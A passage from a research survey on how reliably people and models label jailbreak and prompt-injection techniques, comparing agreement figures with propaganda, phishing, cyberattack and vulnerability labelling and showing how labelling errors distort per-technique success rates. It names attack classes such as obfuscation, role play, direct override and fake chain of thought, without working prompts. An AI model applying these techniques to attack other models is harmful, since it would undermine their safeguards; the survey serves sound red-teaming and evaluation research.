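| The experts disagreed and the models' label matched neither | 11.6% |

On about one prompt in five, two experts independently chose the same category but the models' majority label was different. If the experts' shared label is right, the models were wrong on 29% of the prompts the experts agreed on, which were the clearest cases. When the experts disagreed, the models' label matched the second expert's about five times as often as the first's. A team that replaced its experts with these models would get labels that resemble one expert's more than the other's.

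A fairer standard is how well a second expert would have done the same job. *INFUSE* applies it by comparing how often a model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. The six models fall short by this measure, because the experts matched each other on 72.6% of prompts and the models matched them on 54.2% and 64.8%.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion among AI agents, had two crowd workers answer yes-or-no questions about which of four mechanisms appeared in a conversation. They agreed on 68% of the answers, a kappa of only 0.27, which few researchers would consider dependable. On the questions where they agreed, their answer matched a model scorer's 84% of the time. That figure doesn't make the labels dependable, because it excludes the 32% of questions on which the annotators disagreed, where there is no settled human answer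 for the model to match.

In the audit, the models' majority label looks usable for a few categories, such as keylogging and data exfiltration, if the prompts in those categories came from enough different requests. It does not look usable for exploit kits, USB-based attacks, remote code execution or social engineering. The overall match rate of 71.1% would change in a dataset with a larger share of either group.

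### PIAtlas's labels compared with one person's

Damianakis and Psounis ran the most detailed published check of labels for how injections are built, using 300 templates. They took 150 from benchmarks, with at least two from every source, and 100 at random from the LLMail-Inject competition. They drew the other 50 from templates that Claude had labelled with Obfuscation, Scenario Framing or Output Coercion, because a random sample would have contained too few of these. The first author practised on 20 other templates, then labelled all 300 in shuffled order without seeing Claude's labels or the name of the source dataset.

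The first two columns below give the number of templates labeled with each class. The next two, calculated from the published totals and agreement rates, show where the labels differed.

| Class | Claude | First author | Only Claude | Only the author | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 293 | 294 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Structural Spoofing | 169 | 167 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
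| Obfuscation | 110 | 100 | 12 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Social Engineering | 142 | 131 | 12 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Scenario Framing | 46 | 45 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Output Coercion | 40 | 39 | 4 | 3 | 0.90 |

Agreement was very high for every class, including the less common ones, with kappas between 0.90 and 0.97. The 42 disagreements were spread over 38 templates, so most disputed templates had only one disputed class.

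In 33 of the 42 disagreements, Claude had added a class that the author left out. Damianakis and Psounis treat the author's labels as the reference, so these 33 cases count as false positives. But a person working through 300 templates could overlook a reworded phrase or a brief claim of authority that a model picks up. With only one person's labels, nobody can tell how often each explanation applies. A second annotator who read the 33 cases blind would provide some evidence.

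Confusion between neighbouring classes was rare. Damianakis and Psounis had named four difficult boundaries in advance, such as the one between a real-world pretext and a fictional frame, and found only two templates that Claude and the author had placed on opposite sides of one. Claude and the author mostly disagreed about whether a feature was present or strong enough to count.

Annotators agreed much less on the 34 techniques than on the classes. Krippendorff's alpha with the MASI distance was 0.89 for sets of classes, well within the range that content analysts consider good, and 0.70 for sets of techniques, near the bottom of the range they accept for tentative conclusions.

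Most of the individual technique labels still matched. Claude's precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.94, measured against the author's labels. In trial runs on another sample, Claude gave each template about 3.5 techniques. At that rate, it would add or miss roughly one label for every two templates, which helps explain why only 56% of the technique sets were identical. Damianakis and Psounis warn that analyses of a single technique should allow for this noise.

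These figures show that a model with a detailed codebook can closely reproduce the class labels of a person who helped write it. There was no second annotator, so the figures don't show that the codebook works for anyone else. Even the person who helped write it disagreed with Claude on 44% of the technique sets.

### Why consistency is not validity

Before the main run, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude label 64 templates twice under the same conditions. They also tried giving it four or eight templates per call instead of one. The table shows these results alongside the comparison with the author.

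| Comparison | Identical class sets | Identical technique sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with itself, one template per call | 94% | 83% |
| Claude with four per call against one per call | 84% | 73% |
| Claude with eight per call against one per call | 83% | 73% |
| Claude with the first author | 87.3% | 56% |

Two runs of Claude chose the same technique 83% of the time, but Claude matched the author's labels only 56% of the time. The samples differ, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is probably too large to be random variation. If Claude's errors were all random and two runs never made the same error on the same template, the runs would match only when both were right. An 83% match rate would then mean that each run was right about 91% of the time (0.91² = 0.83), and Claude should also match an accurate reference about 91% of the time. Most of the differences from the author must therefore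 have come from something that a second run would repeat, or from the author's own labels.

The way a model interprets its instructions can cause a stable difference of this kind. *Inter-Agent Influence* examined 48 cases in which people had rejected the model's answer. For three persuasion techniques, the model tended to follow the worked examples in its prompt, which were somewhat broader than the definitions. The human annotators saw both and tended to follow the definitions. Repeated runs of the model would produce the same broad reading, so they would agree very closely with each other. Damianakis and Psounis also gave Claude a worked example for every technique, so a similar effect is possible there, though they did not test for it.

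Adding more models doesn't remove the risk, because models trained on similar text may share a misreading. *INFUSE* notes that agreement among model judges "establishes reliability, not validity". The three-call vote that Damianakis and Psounis use for AutoPI has the same limit.

The number of templates Claude read per call affected its labels. It assigned an average of 3.5 techniques per template when it read them one at a time and 3.3 when it read them in groups. At the class level, switching from one template per call to four changed about as many label sets as switching from Claude to the author did. Someone who repeats the study with the same model and codebook but larger groups, perhaps to save money, could get noticeably different labels. Damianakis and Psounis had decided in advance how they would choose the group size, and they used one template per call for the full run.

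Models also vary in how closely they match people, even on the easier question of whether an attack succeeded. On the 219 items from *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini alone reached a kappa of 0.53 against the human consensus and missed 40% of the attacks that people judged successful. Another automated judge reached 0.92, which is higher than the 0.85 between individual annotators. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because a consensus contains fewer slips than one person's labels. A single careful annotator compared with the consensus of the others would probably also score above 0.85. The same caution applies to *PsychJail*, where model judges had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.89 against the human majority.

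A more expensive model doesn't always match people better. Chang and colleagues got broadly similar accuracy from GPT-5.6-Luna and the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra on most dimensions of their scheme. They attribute some of the remaining difficulty to the questions themselves. For instance, whether an injection changes an agent's actions or only their content can depend on how the system describes its tools. A better model can't settle such a case if the instructions don't specify how to label it.

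## Evidence from labelling persuasion, cyberattacks and software vulnerabilities

Few studies have tested how well people label the technique behind a jailbreak or prompt injection, but researchers in other fields have worked on similar tasks for longer. They ask people to name the persuasion technique in a news article, the method hackers used in a break-in, or the properties of a software flaw. Their results suggest which labels people find hard and why.

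### Propaganda techniques in news articles

Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had annotators mark 18 propaganda techniques in 451 articles. The techniques range from loaded language and name calling to the straw man, in which a writer refutes a distorted version of an opponent's view. The researchers included only techniques that a reader can judge from the article itself. They left out "card stacking", for example, because annotators would have had to check the article against outside sources.

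The researchers also decided against crowd workers because, in early trials, people were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with it. They instead hired professional annotators and gave them definitions and examples.

Two teams of annotators each covered about 220 articles. In each team, two people marked the articles independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on the final labels. The table shows agreement as gamma, a measure used when annotators have to find passages as well as label them. A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement.

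| Comparison | Finding the passage | Finding the passage and naming the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1, the two annotators with each other | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Team 2, the two annotators with each other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Team 1, each annotator with the final labels | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Team 2, each annotator with the final labels | 0.76 and 0.42 | 0.74 and 0.39 |

Da San Martino and colleagues consider gamma a pessimistic measure, but still call the agreement between annotators low. Annotators struggled mostly to find the passages, since having to name the technique as well lowered gamma by only 0.06. They conclude that annotators seldom gave different labels to the same words, and that when they disagreed, one of them had usually missed the passage.

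The teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had marked. The final corpus has 7,485 labelled passages, so one of the two professional annotators had missed nearly four in five of them, unless the teams merged or split many passages during discussion. The teams kept 70% of the passages that one annotator alone had marked but only 31% of another's, which suggests that annotators also had different thresholds for what counted as propaganda.

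The much higher figures in the last two rows measure how closely each person's original work matched a final version made partly from that work, not how well people agreed after discussion. Suppose two annotators each mark ten passages, with none in common, and the team keeps all twenty. The annotators don't agree on any passage, but each has an F1 of 0.67 against the final version because each found half of the final labels and made no false ones.

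Later datasets often report only this second kind of agreement, between annotators and the final labels. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition in detecting propaganda, gives an average gamma of 0.6 and refers readers to the 2019 study for details. The four figures in the bottom right of the table also average 0.6. A reader who saw only that average would not know that the annotators' agreement with each other was below 0.3. *ProBel* (2026), with 23 techniques, reports a gamma of 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English, again between individual annotators and consolidated labels.

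Averages can also hide an annotator who labels differently from the rest. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) compared three annotators with the consolidated labels and reported Krippendorff's alphas of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56. By the convention in content analysis, the mean of 0.77 would be high enough for tentative conclusions, but 0.56 is too low, so a dataset labelled only by the third annotator would not support them.

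More training may help. The annotators for *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) practised in rounds and met after each round to compare labels and discuss their reasons. Pairs of annotators then reached an average F1 of 0.63 with 20 techniques. This score can't be compared with the gammas above, because F1 doesn't correct for chance and this version gave credit for overlapping passages. The test set of 20 articles contained only 46 marked passages, or about two per technique, which is too few to show much about any one technique.

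### Rare techniques and missing context

A few techniques account for most of the labels in these datasets. In the 2019 corpus, loaded language and name calling make up 51% of the labelled passages. There are only 17 examples of bandwagon (an appeal to what everyone else is doing) and 15 of the straw man. An overall agreement figure therefore mostly reflects how well people agree on the common techniques.

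The organizers of the 2020 competition reduced the scheme to 14 techniques. They merged or dropped categories because they were rare, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024). They merged straw man and red herring (an irrelevant distraction) with whataboutism, and bandwagon with "reductio ad Hitlerum", which discredits an idea by linking it to a hated group.

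Those last two have little in common, since one promotes an idea because it is popular and the other attacks an idea because disreputable people support it. Bandwagon would make up only a fifth of the merged category in the 2019 data (17 of 83). If two jailbreak techniques were merged this way, the new category's success rate would mainly reflect the more common one. Merging similar categories that annotators often confuse is easier to justify, because the merged label still has a clear meaning.

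Other schemes have grown to 23 techniques in the SemEval-2023 competition, which covered nine languages, and 25 in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), which sorts them into broader groups such as attacks on reputation and distraction. The Slavic corpus contains 7,412 labels in 222 documents, an average of 33 per document, and a sentence can have more than one label. Da San Martino and colleagues also found that techniques overlap. For instance, writers often use name calling or loaded language to cast doubt on someone.

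The study of memes also shows how much a label can depend on what annotators see. Annotators marked smears 266 times in the text of the memes, but found them in 602 memes when they could also see the pictures. Even a careful reader would have missed many of the smears from the text alone. Missing context could affect some labels for indirect prompt injections in the same way.

### Persuasion in phishing emails

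People can agree very well about persuasion if the task is narrow enough. For *Phishing Codebook* (2024), one researcher coded a full set of phishing emails, and a second person coded the last 50, a tenth of the total. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.93 across features that included the greeting and the company the sender claimed to represent. It was 0.96 for threatening language and 0.80 for urgency cues, the hardest feature.

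The gap between threats and urgency may be less meaningful than it looks, because four emails could account for all of it. If both labels were yes-or-no and each applied to half of the emails, a kappa of 0.96 would mean one disagreement in 50 emails, and a kappa of 0.80 would mean five.

The results are still far better than those for propaganda, even though threats and urgency resemble the appeals to fear that the news annotators had to find. One likely reason is that the researchers chose highly noticeable features so that other teams could use the codebook. The coders also answered the same questions about every email, whereas the news annotators had to search long articles for passages that might fit any of 18 descriptions. Finally, one of the two coders had helped design the study, so an outside team might not do as well.

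The news and email studies differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters most. But they suggest that labelling persuasion isn't always difficult, and that agreement depends heavily on how researchers set up the task.

### Cyberattack techniques that readers must infer

Security companies publish long reports on break-ins, and analysts match the events in them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. Lange, Müller and colleagues (2024) labelled 120 such reports in *AnnoCTR*. At the time, ATT&CK's section on attacks against organizations had 193 techniques and 401 narrower sub-techniques.

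Their work is especially useful because the annotator recorded whether each technique was explicit or implicit. An explicit mention names the technique or uses a synonym, as in a statement that the attackers sent phishing emails with malicious attachments. An implicit mention describes events from which the reader has to work out the technique. For example, a sentence in one report describes infected computers that contacted their controllers and received commands to download and run another malicious program. The annotator labelled this "Ingress Tool Transfer", a term that does not appear in the sentence.

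About two thirds of the mentions were implicit (2,292 of 3,390), ranging from 54% in one security company's reports to 80% in another's. Adversarial prompts are closer to the implicit cases, since attackers rarely name the technique they are using. Some techniques, such as encoding, are easy to see anyway.

All the technique labels came from one graduate student, who had interned with a security group and helped design the scheme. To test the labels, Lange and colleagues asked a security professional with five years' experience to label nine reports. The two annotators' lists of techniques for each report matched with an average F1 of 54%. The second annotator had no time for extended training, so Lange and colleagues believe the figure understates what people could achieve, and they do not consider the comparison a proper agreement study. The figure also combines explicit and implicit mentions,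 so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from inferring techniques that were only implied.

Annotators on the same project agreed much more on simpler labels. Two people marked exactly the same 18 place names in the nine reports and chose the same Wikipedia page for 17 of them. They had more training than the people who labelled techniques, but their task was also simpler. They had to recognize a name, whereas the technique annotators had to choose from a catalogue of 193 entries and often infer what had happened.

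Another result from this project shows how a model can learn one person's own standard. The student and the professional barely agreed on which words counted as general security concepts, with an F1 of 31%, but a model trained on the student's labels reproduced them on other reports with an F1 of 68%. Lange and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the student was consistent. However, someone who saw only the model's score might conclude that "concept" was a well-defined category, even though the professional had understood it quite differently.

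### What a high agreement figure can leave out

Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025) report better agreement on ATT&CK techniques in *CTI-HAL*, with an average alpha of 0.70. They labelled 81 reports and found 116 techniques. Two annotators independently labelled the reports about one hacker group so that the researchers could compare their labels.

The alpha is calculated only on passages that both annotators marked. Della Penna and colleagues give the example of a report in which one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19. A text-matching program found 11 passages that both had marked, and the annotators had chosen the same technique for eight of them. That gave an alpha of 0.67, which counts as substantial agreement on the scale used in the study.

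Most of the annotations don't enter this calculation at all, because 11 of one person's and eight of the other's had no match. If they count as disagreements,

F1 = 2 × 8 matching annotations ÷ (22 + 19) = 0.39

Two other ways of matching the passages give 0.29 and 0.44. These figures may slightly understate agreement, because the annotators could have recorded the same technique in different sentences. Even so, "substantial" describes only their agreement on how to label the passages they had both noticed, which were about half of the passages. The propaganda annotators also noticed different passages, but their gamma scores included that disagreement.

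Asking annotators about one sentence at a time can remove much of the search. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether each technique was present in a given sentence, and kappa averaged 0.76 before disagreements were resolved.

Researchers can also give people a label and ask whether it is right. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers rated how well 147 proposed ATT&CK labels fitted the official definitions, using a three-point scale. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.67. Even when people only have to check a label, they can disagree about how closely an event has to fit the definition. Kappa may understate the two researchers' agreement if nearly all the labels were right.

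### Why experts confuse some techniques

Some ATT&CK techniques look the same in a short description and differ only in purpose. In *SoK: Automated TTP Extraction from CTI Reports*, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on automatic technique labelling and named ambiguity in the catalogues as one of the main obstacles. In their presentation of the work, they give the example of an attacker who edits the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. If the aim is to make a program start whenever someone logs on, the label is "Registry Run Keys". Otherwise, it may be "Modify Registry". They note that even a human expert can find it hard to tell such techniques apart when given only a single sentence.

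*Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who "acquired administrative credentials from the server". This is credential dumping if the attacker extracted the passwords from the computer's memory, but it belongs in another category if they were in an unprotected file. The sentence leaves out where the attacker found the passwords, so more training would not help an annotator choose.

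Meng and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity also makes datasets inconsistent with one another. As evidence, they cite a classifier whose reported accuracy of 75% fell to 25% on another team's dataset. Different labelling habits could cause such a drop, but so could differences in the reports or in the techniques they covered.

Companies' security products also label attacks with ATT&CK. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found that two products can both cover a technique without detecting the same threats. According to Meng and colleagues, the study also found that for 51% of the malicious items that several vendors' products had detected, the products had no technique label in common. Some of these cases may not be real contradictions, because a malicious program can do several things, and one product may flag how it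 arrived while another flags what it did next. But anyone who compared the products by technique would still get misleading results.

The same problem could affect companies that report their models' resistance to "role play". If two companies used that name for different sets of prompts, their success rates would not be comparable, even if each labelled its own prompts perfectly.

### When the same people score a vulnerability again

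Comparing two annotators can show that they disagree with each other, but not whether each would give the same answer again. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested both kinds of consistency. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a standard way to rate how severe a software flaw is. An evaluator answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker could exploit it over a network and whether a user would have to do something first. Each question has two to four possible answers, and a fixed formula turns the evaluator's choices into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five severity levels.

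In the main survey, 196 people who use CVSS at work scored common types of vulnerability. They often disagreed on three of the questions: how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether a user has to take part, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Wunder and colleagues focused on questions that depend little on the particular system, so missing context is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

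Nine months later, 59 of these people scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. This doesn't mean that 68% of the ratings changed. Each person scored four vulnerabilities, and one change was presumably enough to be counted. If every rating had the same chance of changing, independently of the others,

chance that one rating changes = 1 − (1 − 0.68)^(1/4) ≈ 0.25

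So a professional who rated the same flaw twice would have given it a different severity level about a quarter of the time. This figure is higher because the researchers chose the vulnerabilities partly on the basis that experts had said such cases cause disagreement, and because they counted changes between severity levels, which a small change in score can cause. For example, a change from 6.9 to 7.0 moves a flaw from "medium" to "high".

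If each adversarial prompt can have only one label, an equally small change of judgement could lead the same annotator to label a prompt "role play" one month and "direct override" a few months later.

More experience might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that the accuracy of the scores depended more on the questions than on the evaluators' work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. Basic training does seem to matter. In an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, computer science students scored vulnerabilities less accurately than security students and professionals, although the scores of the latter two groups also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out the question about damage beyond the vulnerable component because even the experts who maintain CVSS disagreed about how to answer it.

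In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Both views are reasonable, since a rough severity rating can help a company decide what to repair first even if it is too unreliable to distinguish between two similar flaws.

### How the tasks compare

The table shows results from one study of each task. The last column uses different measures, so it can't rank the tasks precisely.

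| Task | Choices | What annotators read | Who they were | Need for inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, Da San Martino and colleagues | 18 techniques | News articles, 914 words on average | Professional annotators | Moderate | Gamma of 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Phishing, *Phishing Codebook* | A set of noticeable features | Emails | A researcher and a second coder | Low | Average kappa of 0.93 |
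| Cyberattacks, Lange and colleagues | 193 techniques | Reports, about 100 sentences on average | A trained student and a security professional | High, with two thirds of mentions implicit | F1 of 0.54 |
| Vulnerabilities, Wunder and colleagues | Eight questions with two to four answers each | Descriptions of software flaws | Professional CVSS users | High | 68% of people changed a severity rating |

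The number of categories can't fully explain why people disagree. CVSS evaluators had at most four options per question and were still inconsistent, while annotators for *CTI2TTP* agreed fairly well on techniques from a large catalogue when they judged one sentence at a time. Expertise didn't guarantee agreement either, since professionals took part in all three tasks that had poor results. People did best when they had to check for specific, visible features. But the studies differ in several ways, so this pattern is plausible but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

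### What carries over to adversarial prompts

Annotators of prompts will probably miss features too, though less often than annotators of news. The propaganda corpus had about one labelled passage for every three sentences, and some articles may have had none. Someone labelling a jailbreak already knows that the text is an attack, and usually has less to read. The comparison between Claude's and the first author's PIAtlas labels fits this expectation. Agreement was much higher than in the news studies, but most disagreements were again about whether a feature was present at all. Long jailbreaks that list many rules for a persona are more like news articles, so agreement on them may well be lower. Researchers could test this by reporting agreement separately for short and long prompts.

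Visible techniques should also be easier to label than subtle ones in adversarial prompts. An annotator can point to a block of Base64 or a fake system tag, much as the phishing coders could point to a greeting. A vague appeal to duty leaves more room for doubt. Categories that include encoded text can still be hard to apply. PIAtlas's Obfuscation class covers reworded requests as well as encoded ones, and agreement on it was no higher than on Social Engineering. A reader who doesn't know how a request would normally be phrased may not notice that someone has reworded it. Agreement is therefore likely to be higher for encoding when techniques are measured individually, but this advantage may disappear in figures for whole classes.

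Techniques that differ only in purpose are probably as hard to tell apart in prompts as in reports on cyberattacks. The registry example closely resembles the "distraction" technique described earlier, where a reader can see the unrelated task but not always why it is there. A codebook can avoid this problem by defining categories through the text alone, but it may then lose a distinction that matters to people who defend against attacks.

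Political bias, which ruled out crowd workers for labelling propaganda, is less of a concern with adversarial prompts. Few annotators will have strong feelings about a made-up password, so they have less reason to overlook a technique because they sympathize with the writer. Crowd workers may therefore be better suited to labelling prompts than propaganda, provided they can learn the codebook.

None of the percentages in these studies can serve as an estimate of how reliably people label prompts. The F1 of 54% comes from an annotator with little training, who used a catalogue more than five times as large as PIAtlas's list of 34 techniques. The retest figure for CVSS comes from cases that researchers had picked for their difficulty. But the retest would be easy to repeat with a few hundred prompts, and would show how much of the disagreement between two people also occurs when one person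 labels the same prompts twice.

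## How labelling errors change per-technique success rates

A published success rate for role play covers every prompt that annotators labelled "role play", including any they labelled wrongly. It is therefore an average over whatever techniques those prompts actually use.

### The observed rate is a weighted average

For any label,

observed success rate = sum over all techniques of (share of the label's prompts that really use the technique × the technique's true success rate)

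This assumes that each prompt has one correct label and that, among prompts with the same true technique, annotators mislabel successful prompts at the same rate as failed ones.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 prompts, of which 200 use technique A and 800 use technique B. Technique A succeeds 60% of the time and technique B succeeds 10% of the time. Annotators label 85% of the A prompts correctly but mislabel 10% of the B prompts as A.

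| | Truly A | Truly B | Total | Successes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 170 | 80 | 250 | 102 + 8 = 110 | 44% |
| Labelled B | 30 | 720 | 750 | 18 + 72 = 90 | 12% |

The true gap of 50 percentage points shrinks to 32. Technique A also looks more common than it is, with 25% of the labels instead of 20%, because the annotators wrongly labelled 80 prompts as A and missed only 30 that were A.

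When there are only two techniques,

observed gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

Here 68% of the A labels and 96% of the B labels are right, so the gap is 50 × 0.64 = 32 points.

The annotators' labels match the correct ones for 89% of prompts, and kappa is 0.69. Content analysts would accept that kappa for tentative conclusions, yet the labelling errors have removed more than a third of the gap in success rates. Most studies report agreement between two annotators instead, because nobody knows the correct labels. If both annotators had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, their kappa with each other would be 0.48.

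### Rare techniques

Now suppose only 20 of the 1,000 prompts use technique A, and everything else stays the same. The annotators find 17 of the 20, but they also mislabel 98 of the 980 B prompts as A. About 20 of the 115 prompts labelled A succeed, so A's observed rate is 17% instead of 60%. B's observed rate is still about 10%.

Kappa falls from 0.69 to 0.23, although the annotators recognize each technique just as well as before. Raw agreement rises from 89.0% to 89.9%.

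Nearly all the error in A's observed success rate comes from B prompts wrongly labelled A. If the annotators had missed three A prompts but mislabelled no B prompts, A's observed rate would still be 60% on average. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they misclassify who was exposed to a risk. In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) simulated studies of 5,000 people in which one person in ten had an exposure that doubled their risk. When the measurement missed 40% of exposed people but counted no unexposed people as exposed, the estimated risk ratio averaged 1.90. When it identified every exposed person but counted 20% of unexposed people as exposed, the ratio fell to 1.36.

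In the PIAtlas comparison, most disagreements were over classes that Claude added and the first author left out. If those additions were mistakes, they were the kind that most distorts a rare technique's success rate.

### Errors that exaggerate or reverse a difference

Labelling errors unrelated to success shrink the gap between two techniques on average, but they can widen it in a single dataset. Whitcomb and Naimi give an example with a true risk ratio of 2.00. The observed ratio is 1.83 if a study misses exactly 10% of exposed people in both the sick and the healthy groups, but 2.04 if it happens to miss 8% of those in the sick group and 13% of those in the healthy group. In one of their simulated scenarios, misclassification raised the estimate in 46% of the studies, usually by a small amount.

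With three or more categories, even the average can mislead. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, showed that errors unrelated to the outcome can exaggerate the effect of an intermediate category or reverse its direction. The same can happen with jailbreaks. Suppose researchers have these prompts:

- 300 that use role play, with a 50% success rate
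- 100 that use direct override, with a 10% success rate
- 100 that use encoding, with a 15% success rate

The annotators' only mistake is to label 60 of the role-play prompts "direct override". That label then covers 160 prompts, of which about 40 succeed (10 direct override and 30 role-play), so its observed success rate is 25%. Direct override now appears to work better than encoding, although it actually works less well.

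### Annotators who know the outcome

Suppose technique A has 200 prompts, technique B has 800, and both succeed 20% of the time. Labelling errors unrelated to success would leave both rates at 20%, because any mixture of the two has the same rate. But suppose the annotators can see the model's responses and expect A to be powerful. They label every A prompt correctly but mislabel 10% of the B prompts as A, including 40 of the 160 that succeeded and 40 of the 640 that failed. A's observed rate becomes 80 out of 280 (29%) and B's becomes 120 out of 720 (17%), a 12-point difference caused by the labelling errors.

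*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples in which errors that were almost unrelated to the outcome could still exaggerate a difference.

There is good evidence of this kind of error in medicine. *Recall (report) bias and reliability in the retrospective assessment of melanoma risk* (Weinstock, Colditz and colleagues, 1991) compared nurses' answers to the same questions before and after some of them were diagnosed with melanoma, a skin cancer. After the diagnosis, these women were more likely to report that they tanned poorly, but their answers about hair colour did not shift. *Example of Differential Misclassification Bias* (Martin) explains that poor tanning was associated with 1.6 times the odds of melanoma in the later answers, but with no difference in the earlier ones.

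Women without melanoma answered the questions about hair colour and tanning ability equally consistently over time, with a correlation of 0.76 for each. A reliability figure from those women would not have revealed that the tanning question was biased. Tanning ability is also more a matter of judgement than hair colour, which suggests that labels for vague techniques such as persuasion are at greater risk of bias than labels for Base64 encoding.

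Researchers can hide the model's response from annotators to reduce the risk that knowing whether a prompt worked will influence how they label it. This is easy to do because annotators rarely need to see the response. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology. In each pair, only one team had recorded its data without knowing which group each subject belonged to. The teams that knew reported effects about 27% larger on average. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so blinding might not account for the whole gap.

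### Missing labels and missing failures

A missing label can also change a success rate. Suppose experts and novices each make 100 attempts with the same technique, and the experts succeed 50 times and the novices 10 times. The technique's true success rate is 30%. If half of the novices' successes and half of their failures have no label, the observed rate rises to 55 out of 150, or 37%. Something similar could happen in work such as AutoPI, where Damianakis and Psounis had to exclude more texts from some attack tools than from others.

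The problem is worst when researchers record techniques only for attacks that worked. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking contest for testing intrusion detection that required teams to write up only their final validated run. The organizers therefore could not study how techniques changed over earlier attempts, and nobody could calculate success rates from the write-ups because most of the failures would be missing.

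Even when a success rate has a clear denominator, readers can mistake what it measures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports what happened when successful attacks from a public competition were tried on other models. Three strategies had the highest success rates, at about 30%, while "Fake Chain of Thought", which had ranked first in the main analysis, had a rate of 27%. These rates measure how often attacks that have already worked also work on another model, which could be quite different from a strategy's success rate over all attempts.

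### Errors in judging success

Even perfect technique labels can't correct mistakes by the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected rate as

observed rate = share of successes that the judge recognizes × true rate + share of failures that the judge wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)

In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but the observed success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge recognizes 90% of the first system's successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures as successes, while for the second system those figures are 76% and 16%. Overall accuracy hides the difference because it treats missed successes and miscounted failures alike, although the first lower the observed rate and the second raise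 it.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the same applies to jailbreak methods. They cite research in which judges counted made-up answers as successes, and suggest that attacks using meaningless strings of characters may produce more of these answers. False alarms matter most for weak techniques, because more of their attempts fail and can be wrongly counted as successes.

Errors in the technique label and the verdict can also be linked. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a review of research on workplace and environmental hazards, warns about studies that take both the exposure and the illness from one questionnaire. A similar problem could arise if a single model call assigns both labels. A model that can't read an encoding might miss the technique and also mark an encoded harmful reply as harmless.

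### Credit when prompts have several labels

If annotators give a prompt every label that applies, researchers usually count a success once for each labelled technique. A technique can then look effective because it often appears in the same prompts as techniques that work. In the following made-up example, telling the model not to refuse has no effect.

| Techniques in the prompt | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
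|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Persona and ban on refusing | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Ban on refusing only | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Neither | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The ban appears in 100 prompts, of which 33 succeed. A table of per-technique rates would therefore show 33% for the ban, compared with 5% for prompts with no technique. Every label is correct, but 32 of the ban's 33 successes come from prompts that also have a persona. The rates for techniques that often appear together also move together, because they share many of the same prompts.

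### The Sapienza red-teaming challenge

In the challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English text. Each student spent a two-hour session on some of nine tasks, which ranged from eliciting gender bias to getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations (13.6%).

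The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, using their own taxonomy of 50 strategies in seven families. They had refined the taxonomy with examples from the same challenge, and they allowed several labels per conversation. They do not report how closely annotators agreed or whether annotators knew which attacks had worked.

GPT-5 later read 91 of the successful conversations, without the model's last reply. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, it found only 26% of the family labels that people had assigned. The researchers had asked GPT-5 for techniques that were likely to succeed, so it may have left out others it had noticed, and the comparison is not a fair test of the human labels. But it also doesn't show that a second reader would reproduce those labels.

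The table below includes two categories outside the seven families. "Automatic attacks" are triggers that other researchers had found by algorithm, and "no technique" means that a student simply made the request. The interval for each rate comes from the Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage. The column after the interval gives the smallest number of successful conversations that, if moved to the next row, would make the two rows change places.

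| Category | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval (own calculation) | Moves needed (own calculation) | Rate on the project page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 12 of 51 | 23.5% | 14–37% | 4 | 23.5% |
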